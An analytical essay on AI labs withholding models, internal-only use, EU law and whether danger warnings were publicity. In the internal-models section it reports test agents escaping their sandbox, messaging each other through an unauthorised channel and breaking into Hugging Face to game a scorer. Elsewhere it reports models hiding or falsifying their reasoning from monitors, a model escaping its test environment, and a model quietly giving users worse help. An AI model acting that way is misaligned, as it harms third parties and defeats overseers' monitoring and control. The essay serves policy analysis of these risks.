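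Foreign models limit what even a fair and open law could achieve. An American law would not have stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so blocking an American model would probably give defenders a few months at most against people who can run a Chinese one. Those months may still be worth having if defenders can patch faster than open-source maintainers did in 2026.

Any such law would also need a test for when to act. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, is drafting a scale that rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would add very little to existing tools and so score very low on that measure. A regulator shouldn't simply adopt a scale written by the companies it regulates. But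 a duty to compare a jailbroken model with what is already available would probably have shortened the June suspension considerably.

A power to block releases would not stop a developer from using a blocked model internally. The August framework reportedly limits employees' access while officials examine a model, but only if the company has chosen to submit it.

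## Models kept inside the laboratories in 2026

A developer that withholds a model usually keeps using it. Employees write code and do research with it, and they run copies of it as agents that work through long tasks without a person guiding each step. They also test it for dangerous abilities, sometimes with its safeguards turned down to see how much it can do. Withholding the model stops outsiders from misusing it, but the model can still do damage while the developer runs it. Outsiders also can't examine it or prepare for what it can do.

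In July 2026 a model that OpenAI had never planned to release led a break-in at another company.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face investigated this attack with a downloadable model because hosted models refused to help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous AI system, though the company did not yet know which model the system used.

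Five days later OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the attack came from its own models. It had been testing them, with reduced safeguards, on a set of difficult hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 9 July. The other, an unreleased research prototype, carried out most of the attack.

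| Date in 2026 | What happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees models under test reaching the internet without permission | 26 August, from OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue | 26 August, from OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | The models break into Hugging Face's servers | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | 26 August, from OpenAI |
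| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads it to the culprits | 21 July, from OpenAI |

OpenAI asked Hugging Face, the victim, about the attack before knowing that OpenAI itself was responsible. Hugging Face had already detected the intruders and begun to contain them by the time OpenAI's security team contacted it about OpenAI's role.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with public models or datasets. Inside OpenAI, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool, and gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems. They also got into four accounts on other companies' services.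 OpenAI said its customers' data was not affected.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises an analysis by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages through a channel they had no permission to use, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that nobody had told them to make. They had already found a way to produce the answers to the exercises without solving them, and the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could get it to accept those answers. The attack didn't help them, because the scorer OpenAI was using didn't make the check they were trying to get past.

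On 28 July OpenAI announced that it had deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and closed it to researchers. A week earlier OpenAI had called it a "pre-release model", but now said it had never intended to release the prototype. The distinction later mattered in Europe.

### Weaker safeguards inside than outside

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company ran these tests without the safeguards used in its public products. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it.

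OpenAI also had programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight. People had also missed simpler warnings. When the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the staff who dealt with it didn't grasp the significance of what colleagues had seen in May, and the tests soon resumed.

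A company can't put all the public safeguards on every internal test, because it has to measure what a model could do for someone who bypassed them, and it learns very little about that from a model that refuses every hacking exercise. Such tests need better isolation and constant monitoring instead. Since the incident, OpenAI has told staff to pause an activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

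The company also paused the training of new models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August, according to Fortune (2026).

Within weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests. The UK's AISI has published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by an agent in one of its own cybersecurity tests, so having a government institute run the tests doesn't remove the danger either.

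### Does European law cover a model that nobody can buy?

By early December the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked both companies for information and was assessing their replies.

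It had sent those requests in October. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act within the Commission, reportedly considered them insufficient. Among other questions, the office asked leading developers whether their models run in environments the models cannot escape.

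The AI Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models that a company has not put on the market. On a plain reading, this exemption covers the OpenAI prototype. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the duty to report serious incidents also applies only once a model is on the market.

One reply is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model that is attacking another company's servers is no longer in a laboratory. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, told MLex (2026) that the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" for escaped agents. The other main reply is that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, as the Commission told MLex. The Commission planned to decide case by case, which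 Sergey Lagodinsky, a German lawmaker who helped negotiate the Act, thought too uncertain.

Uuk's reading fits the Act's purpose better, because Hugging Face suffered the same damage whether or not anyone could buy the prototype. But under that reading, the law applies only after an escape. The Commission's broader reading would let regulators check a company's precautions beforehand, though it stretches the ordinary meaning of "market" far. GPT-5.6 Sol is an easier case because it went on sale during the attack, but it had the smaller role in the attack.

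Even if the Commission wins the argument, some of its powers are poorly suited to internal models. An order to withdraw a model from sale has no effect if the lab never sold it. Fines or a demand for access could still hurt the lab.

### Models rated "Critical" that the public could use

OpenAI kept the prototype internal but went on to release models it considered more dangerous than any it had sold before. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. According to OpenAI, a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

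OpenAI could still release Astra if it judged the safeguards good enough. It opened the most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers first and planned to admit more defenders later. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the public version interrupts work that looks like an attack. A ChatGPT user may have to review the flagged action, while a task run by software through the API stops. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes halt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. The safeguards were meant to prevent criminal use and to stop the model from acting on its own.

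In November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rated "Critical". By then a high danger rating no longer meant that a company would keep a model from the public.

Release also let more people look for faults. In late September AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. That is an unwelcome result for a model on general sale, but customers and regulators know about it. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports another outside examination, though it was unclear what would happen if the agency found a serious problem.

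### What employees told Axios

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many people at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

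They were partly concerned that monitoring might stop working. Companies often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. The sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people watching. If so, the monitors that OpenAI strengthened after July could become less useful as the models improve.

Employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought the control problem was fixable, so a delay would be worthwhile. Others doubted this and wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profits first.

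OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes how its own staff use a model. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security work. Neither company named a test result that would make it stop training.

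The sources are anonymous, and a couple of dozen people can't show how common these fears are among thousands of employees. But their accounts are more credible than an ordinary leak because they match what OpenAI had already admitted about July, and because many of the sources had something to lose if their employers took the advice.

### The case for and against internal-only use

Restricting a model to internal use works best against deliberate misuse by the public. Suppose one person in 10,000 would use a very strong model for a serious crime. That would be 1,000 people among 10 million subscribers, but most likely nobody among 5,000 employees. The developer also knows who is using the model and can shut it down, as OpenAI did with its prototype.

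But the number of human users matters much less if the worry is that the model itself will get out of control. No OpenAI employee set out to hack anyone in July, yet one series of tests still produced hundreds of attacking agents. The best argument of the employees who want training stopped is that if a company can't contain a model in a test, it can't safely use that model for the company's own research either.

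Keeping the strongest models internal would also give a few companies a large advantage. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics for more than 150 years. A company could also use such a model to design products or find flaws in other people's software, while competitors and governments worked with weaker ones. Some people told Mills that companies could share the benefits by selling products in particular fields. This would spread some of the benefits, but the companies would still choose the fields and the customers.

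Outside scrutiny would probably shrink. METR and Redwood learned a great deal about the July attack, but only because OpenAI gave them access. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces their statement that three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total, and OpenAI had asked them to concentrate on one week of July. Regulators had less information. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* quotes Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, on the attack: "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The AI Office's unit for testing advanced models had 36 people at the time and had struggled to get access even to models that companies had announced.

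OpenAI expected many other models, including downloadable ones, to match the prototype's abilities soon. If those abilities are kept secret, defenders such as banks can't use the months before then to prepare. The developer could warn a bank or let its security team use the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but then the model is no longer strictly internal.

The effect on the speed of research is harder to predict. A company that doesn't serve millions of customers can spend more of its computing power on building the next model, and can use the current one to do part of the work. It also skips the safety work required for a public launch, and it gets fewer outside reports of faults. But sales help pay for the computing, so a company that gave them up might have to slow down. An internal-only policy seems most dangerous for a company rich enough to do without the revenue, because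 it could keep accelerating while outsiders saw very little of what it was doing.

Lagodinsky argues that the danger arises when the technology exists, not when the public gets it, and that companies may have to reduce some risks before launch. A rule could then apply once a model reaches a certain training cost or ability, instead of when it is released. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow or shut down any model that cost at least $100 million to train, whether or not anybody outside the company can use it.

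## Were the warnings publicity?

A company that warns the public about its own model is also advertising how powerful the model is. Critics accused OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in 2026 of issuing the warnings to get attention.

### The charge against OpenAI

Days after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at NVIDIA and the California Institute of Technology, accused OpenAI on Twitter of using claims of danger as clickbait. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the argument at more length (Lipton, 2019). He considered GPT-2 good work, but said it followed the same path as the rest of the field and that any of dozens of laboratories could be expected to produce something similar within a month or two. He argued that withholding it would therefore achieve nothing except publicity. He added that OpenAI habitually promoted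 immature work by stressing its dangers, and had probably orchestrated the press coverage.

OpenAI had certainly planned for coverage. The Next Web reports that the company emailed selected journalists in advance on condition that they publish nothing before a set time. Such embargoes are routine, as the article acknowledges, but this one explains why so many alarming stories appeared on the same day.

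Events moved more slowly than Lipton had forecast. The Grover team took more than three months to announce a comparable model, and the public waited six months for one it could download. Lipton also conceded that OpenAI's researchers might have been genuinely worried, and he took the danger of fake text seriously. In 2015 he had trained a network to write product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. He complained that a press release with dancing text was a bad way to start a serious discussion.

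Jack Clark replied to Anandkumar by repeating OpenAI's fears about impersonation and fake news. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision on broader grounds, arguing that AI research can't progress sustainably unless researchers consider how people will misuse what they release. Oren Etzioni, who ran the institute that helped build Grover, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the attempt at a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

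Etzioni's distinction is useful because OpenAI could have withheld GPT-2 without telling journalists first. But OpenAI also wanted to start a debate about publication norms, which would have been hard to do quietly. The publicity is therefore about what one would expect whether the lab wanted attention for itself or for the problem.

### The charge against Anthropic

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, made the charge most bluntly in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, written in June 2026 when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. He summarised Anthropic's method as "Scare, hype, release". The company had called one model too dangerous, its valuation had jumped, and two months later it was selling the same kind of model to anyone who could pay. Marcus also pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Clark had all worked on the GPT-2 announcement before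 they co-founded Anthropic.

Some of the same people were involved in the 2019 warnings and the later ones, but this fits both explanations. They might have learned in 2019 that warnings attract reporters and issued more for publicity, or they might have kept warning because they had been worried about dangerous models since then.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, was just as dismissive. Telecomlive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun* quotes the reply he posted to AISLE's claim that cheaper models could do much of the same analysis: "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion". His accusation differs from Marcus's because, if Anthropic was deluding itself, it believed the warning.

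Sam Altman called Anthropic's approach fear-based marketing shortly before OpenAI restricted its own cybersecurity model to vetted users. OpenAI had planned the restriction before he made the remark. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) cites an Axios report from early April that OpenAI was preparing a cybersecurity system for a small group of partners. Altman could have believed both that the danger was real and that Anthropic was exploiting it for publicity. Still, OpenAI's conduct is better evidence of what it believed than his remark about a competitor.

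### The case for taking Anthropic at its word

Simon Willison, an independent programmer who has followed these models closely, agreed that saying a model is "too dangerous to release" is a great way to create buzz. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, still thought the caution was justified, and he checked one of the claims himself. He found OpenBSD's public notice of a repair dated 25 March, 13 days before the announcement, and traced the change in the source code, where the surrounding lines were 27 years old, as claimed.

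Willison also relied on people with nothing to sell. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, had said that AI-written security reports were mostly rubbish until about a month earlier, when they suddenly became good. His account supports the general alarm better than it supports restricting one model, because those reports came from tools people could already use.

Anthropic gave some of its warnings in private. According to Nolan, it had told US officials about the model at least a month before the announcement, which brought it no publicity at the time. It had another reason to stay on good terms with Washington, though, because in March it had sued the Defense Department for labelling it a supply-chain risk. Clark, by then at Anthropic, called that a narrow contract dispute and said "the government has to know about this stuff", according to *Anthropic co-founder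 confirms the company briefed the Trump administration on Mythos* (2026). The same article mentions reports that Trump officials were encouraging five large banks to test the model, which would help Anthropic sell it.

### When a warning is informative

Spence's work on signalling suggests a way to weigh all this. A warning tells outsiders something about a developer's motives if a developer without real concern would not pay its price. For a developer deciding whether to withhold a model, the condition is

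private gain < price of withholding < private gain + value placed on the harm avoided

The price is mostly lost sales and lost standing. The private gain covers attention, investment and any other benefit to the company. Suppose that withholding costs a developer $300 million and brings it $100 million in private benefits. Only a developer that values the harm avoided at more than $200 million will do it, so outsiders learn something. If the private benefits are worth $500 million, a developer that cares about nothing but money will withhold the model too, and its warning reveals nothing about its motives. (The warning may still be true.)

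Outsiders rarely know these amounts, so they have to work with probabilities. Someone might think a developer is as likely to be sincere as not, and that a sincere developer would withhold such a model 90% of the time. If they think an insincere developer would withhold it 60% of the time, the decision to withhold should raise their estimate that the developer is sincere from 50% to only 60%. If they think an insincere developer would withhold it 10% of the time, their estimate should rise to 90%.

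### What OpenAI and Anthropic paid

OpenAI had nothing to sell in 2019, so it gave up no revenue. The warning made it famous, but it lost some standing with other researchers, several of whom mocked it publicly. That probably hurt OpenAI, because it recruited from the same community. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July, five months after the announcement, though nobody has shown that the warning influenced the investment.

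Anthropic had much more to lose. Fortune (2026) put its annual revenue run rate, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, at $30 billion in April. The rate had passed $47 billion by the release of Fable 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. At the average of those rates, Anthropic took in about $6.6 billion during the 63 days of the restriction. If selling Mythos Preview to the public would have raised that by 5%, the company gave up roughly $330 million. The 5% is a guess, but the run rate grew by more than half without public sales of the model, so the restriction can't have hurt the company very badly.

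The help for defenders cost little by comparison. At April's rate, the $100 million in credits equalled about 29 hours of sales, and the $4 million in donations equalled 70 minutes. Once partners had used up their credits, a job with 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens would have cost them $500. The same job would have cost $200 on Fable 5 in June.

Then there is the share offering. Reporters were already asking in April what the restriction meant for it.

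| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces and restricts Mythos Preview |
| by 1 June | It has raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion |
| 1 June | It confidentially files draft papers for a share offering |
| 9 June | It releases Fable 5 |
| 26 October | It files the papers publicly |
| 10 November | It proposes a price of $70 to $78 a share |
| 18 November | It sets the price at $83 |

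*Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* (Fiegerman, 2026) gives the June valuation, and *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Ortutay, 2026) puts the November valuation at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic itself sold about 956 million shares, according to its pricing announcement (2026), which comes to $79 billion at $83 each. If its reputation for having a uniquely powerful model raised the share price by only 0.5%, that reputation brought in about $400 million, more than the sales the company may have lost.

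No one can tell whether the warning raised the price. Investors had another obvious reason to pay more, since the run rate had been $19 billion only weeks before the Mythos announcement. The Next Web's headline also placed the Fable 5 release "days before" the offering, but they were more than five months apart. Still, the sums are close enough that a purely commercial company might have made the same choice, so restricting Mythos Preview is by itself fairly weak evidence of sincerity.

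Anthropic's decision not to sell Claude in 2022 is better evidence of sincere concern, because the company was small, needed the money and got little public attention.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company's filing for its public offering warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic might have stressed such risks if it thought fear would raise its share price. But companies routinely list everything that might go wrong in these filings, partly because investors can sue over what they leave out, so the warning is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives.

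The rest of the filing seems to have been calmer. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by the blogger who had objected to Anthropic's weaker safety policy, found that the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This counts against the simplest version of the publicity theory, because Anthropic apparently did not think that frightening investors would sell shares. The finding offers little comfort to anyone who hoped the company would give up a lot of money to prevent harm. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand but had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing.

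### Servers and running costs

Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, wrote in May that sceptics had suspected from the start that Anthropic restricted access because it lacked the capacity to serve the public. Lee added that this accusation was getting louder as Anthropic's service became less reliable. Anthropic said safety was its only motive.

Anthropic's own draft post weakens that claim. In the draft, which Anthropic accidentally exposed in March and The Information quotes, the company described Mythos as very expensive to serve and said it would have to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". So Anthropic had written down a practical reason to wait before it announced the restriction. Fable 5 is priced 60% below Mythos Preview, as one would expect if the engineers had solved some of the problem by June, although prices don't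 always follow costs.

A shortage of servers also reduces the revenue lost to the restriction. If every processor is busy, each customer who uses Mythos displaces someone using another Claude model, so restricting Mythos loses only the difference in revenue between the two. The estimate of $330 million would then be too high.

The shortage of servers probably explains part of why the public got nothing in April, and concern about hacking explains who got access and which abilities Anthropic kept back afterwards. A company that is only short of servers usually raises the price, limits each customer's use or starts a waiting list. It doesn't need to pick customers who maintain browsers and operating systems, or to route questions about hacking to a weaker model once it has enough capacity. In November, Anthropic was still restricting the version without those safeguards, although its price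 had fallen by more than half.

### Protection against copying

Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, describes another commercial pressure. Leading laboratories spend billions on a model, and competitors, mostly Chinese, then train cheap open-weight models on its answers. A model that only about 50 known organisations can use is much harder to copy that way.

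Some of Fable 5's safeguards plainly serve this purpose. *Behold Mythos!* (2026) reports that the model's filters also flag attempts to copy it and requests for help building advanced AI. Willison pointed out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that Anthropic first had the model give worse help to users who made the second kind of request, without telling them. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and justified it as a way to avoid speeding up developers whose safeguards might be weaker. After complaints, it switched to openly passing the requests to Claude Opus 4.8.

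Nobody hides a measure from users to get publicity, so the secrecy is evidence against that motive. The secrecy doesn't distinguish a safety motive from a profit motive, because slowing down a careless competitor serves both. However, the risk of copying is a rather weak explanation for the April restriction, because that risk was at least as great in June, when Anthropic opened the model to everyone and relied on filters to catch the copiers.

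### Four tests

A developer's motives are hard to observe, but we can observe some of its conduct. A developer that means its warning should be willing to publish evidence that others can check, let outsiders test the model, say in advance what conditions would make release acceptable, and release the model when those conditions are met rather than when a competitor catches up.

| Test | GPT-2 | Mythos Preview |
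|---|---|---|
| Checkable evidence | Partly: a paper, a small version and samples, but no actual misuse | Mostly: repaired flaws anyone could look up, and hashes for some of the others |
| Outside verification | Partly: four university groups, under licence | Yes: a government institute, partner companies and later sceptical auditors |
| Conditions for release | None in February, loose ones by August | Yes, but with no measurable standard |
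| Reason for release | Mixed: no sign of misuse, but a public copy already existed | Mixed: better safeguards, but a sudden change of position |

Mythos Preview does better on the first two tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model is 244 pages long and includes embarrassing episodes as well as high scores. In one episode, according to The Decoder, an earlier version got out of its test environment and posted details of how it had done so on public websites. Such stories could also attract publicity, but that motive less easily explains why Anthropic let outsiders run the model on their own terms, since some of them, including curl's founder, were unimpressed.

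Anthropic had promised in April to try its new safeguards on an Opus model first, and it released two Opus models before Fable 5. But it never said what failure rate it would accept, so outsiders couldn't tell when the condition for release had been met. OpenAI was even vaguer about its conditions in February 2019, but by August it had named findings that would stop it from publishing the full GPT-2.

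The last test is the least conclusive. OpenAI had seen no such findings by November 2019, but by then the public already had the Brown students' copy. Anthropic credited its safeguards, but less than three weeks earlier it had written that no company had good enough safeguards. Competition doesn't explain the timing of Anthropic's release well either. GPT-5.5 had been on sale since April and was much worse at building exploits. The stronger GPT-5.6 had not yet appeared, though Anthropic may have seen it coming. A company that had only been waiting for its rivals might also have released everything, which Anthropic did not do.

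The evidence that Anthropic meant its warning is much stronger than the evidence that OpenAI meant its own in 2019. OpenAI's staff may have been just as sincere, but they asked the public to take more on trust.

### How a warning can be sincere and good for business

Thompson, who sympathises with the cynics, thinks Anthropic's safety arguments work because the company believes them. Researchers who fear advanced AI want to work there, their work makes the models better, and the precautions they favour often happen to help the business. For example, Anthropic decided to keep customers' requests for 30 days to catch jailbreaks. It said it would not train on them, but Thompson notes how valuable the data would be if it changed its mind. He compares the company to Apple, which has always presented self-serving decisions as good for users, "and often they were".

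Competition could favor laboratories whose beliefs about safety match their commercial interests, without anyone planning it. A laboratory that regularly loses customers because of its precautions will tend to shrink or drop the precautions, while one whose precautions also attract staff, investors and cautious corporate buyers will grow. After a few years, the largest safety-minded company is likely to be one whose beliefs and interests mostly coincide.

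That should make outsiders doubt a sincere company's judgement, though not its honesty. People find it easier to believe things that benefit them. Anthropic's staff may overrate dangers that make their company important and underrate those that would require it to stop selling. LeCun's charge of self-delusion is therefore harder to dismiss than Marcus's charge of showmanship, and of the four tests, only outside verification does much to address it.

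Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that the most striking thing about the Mythos decision was how much everyone depended on "a handful of private actors who aren't accountable to the public". The UK's AI Security Institute reduced that dependence a little by running the model on its own simulated network, which produced results that were unaffected by Anthropic's motives.
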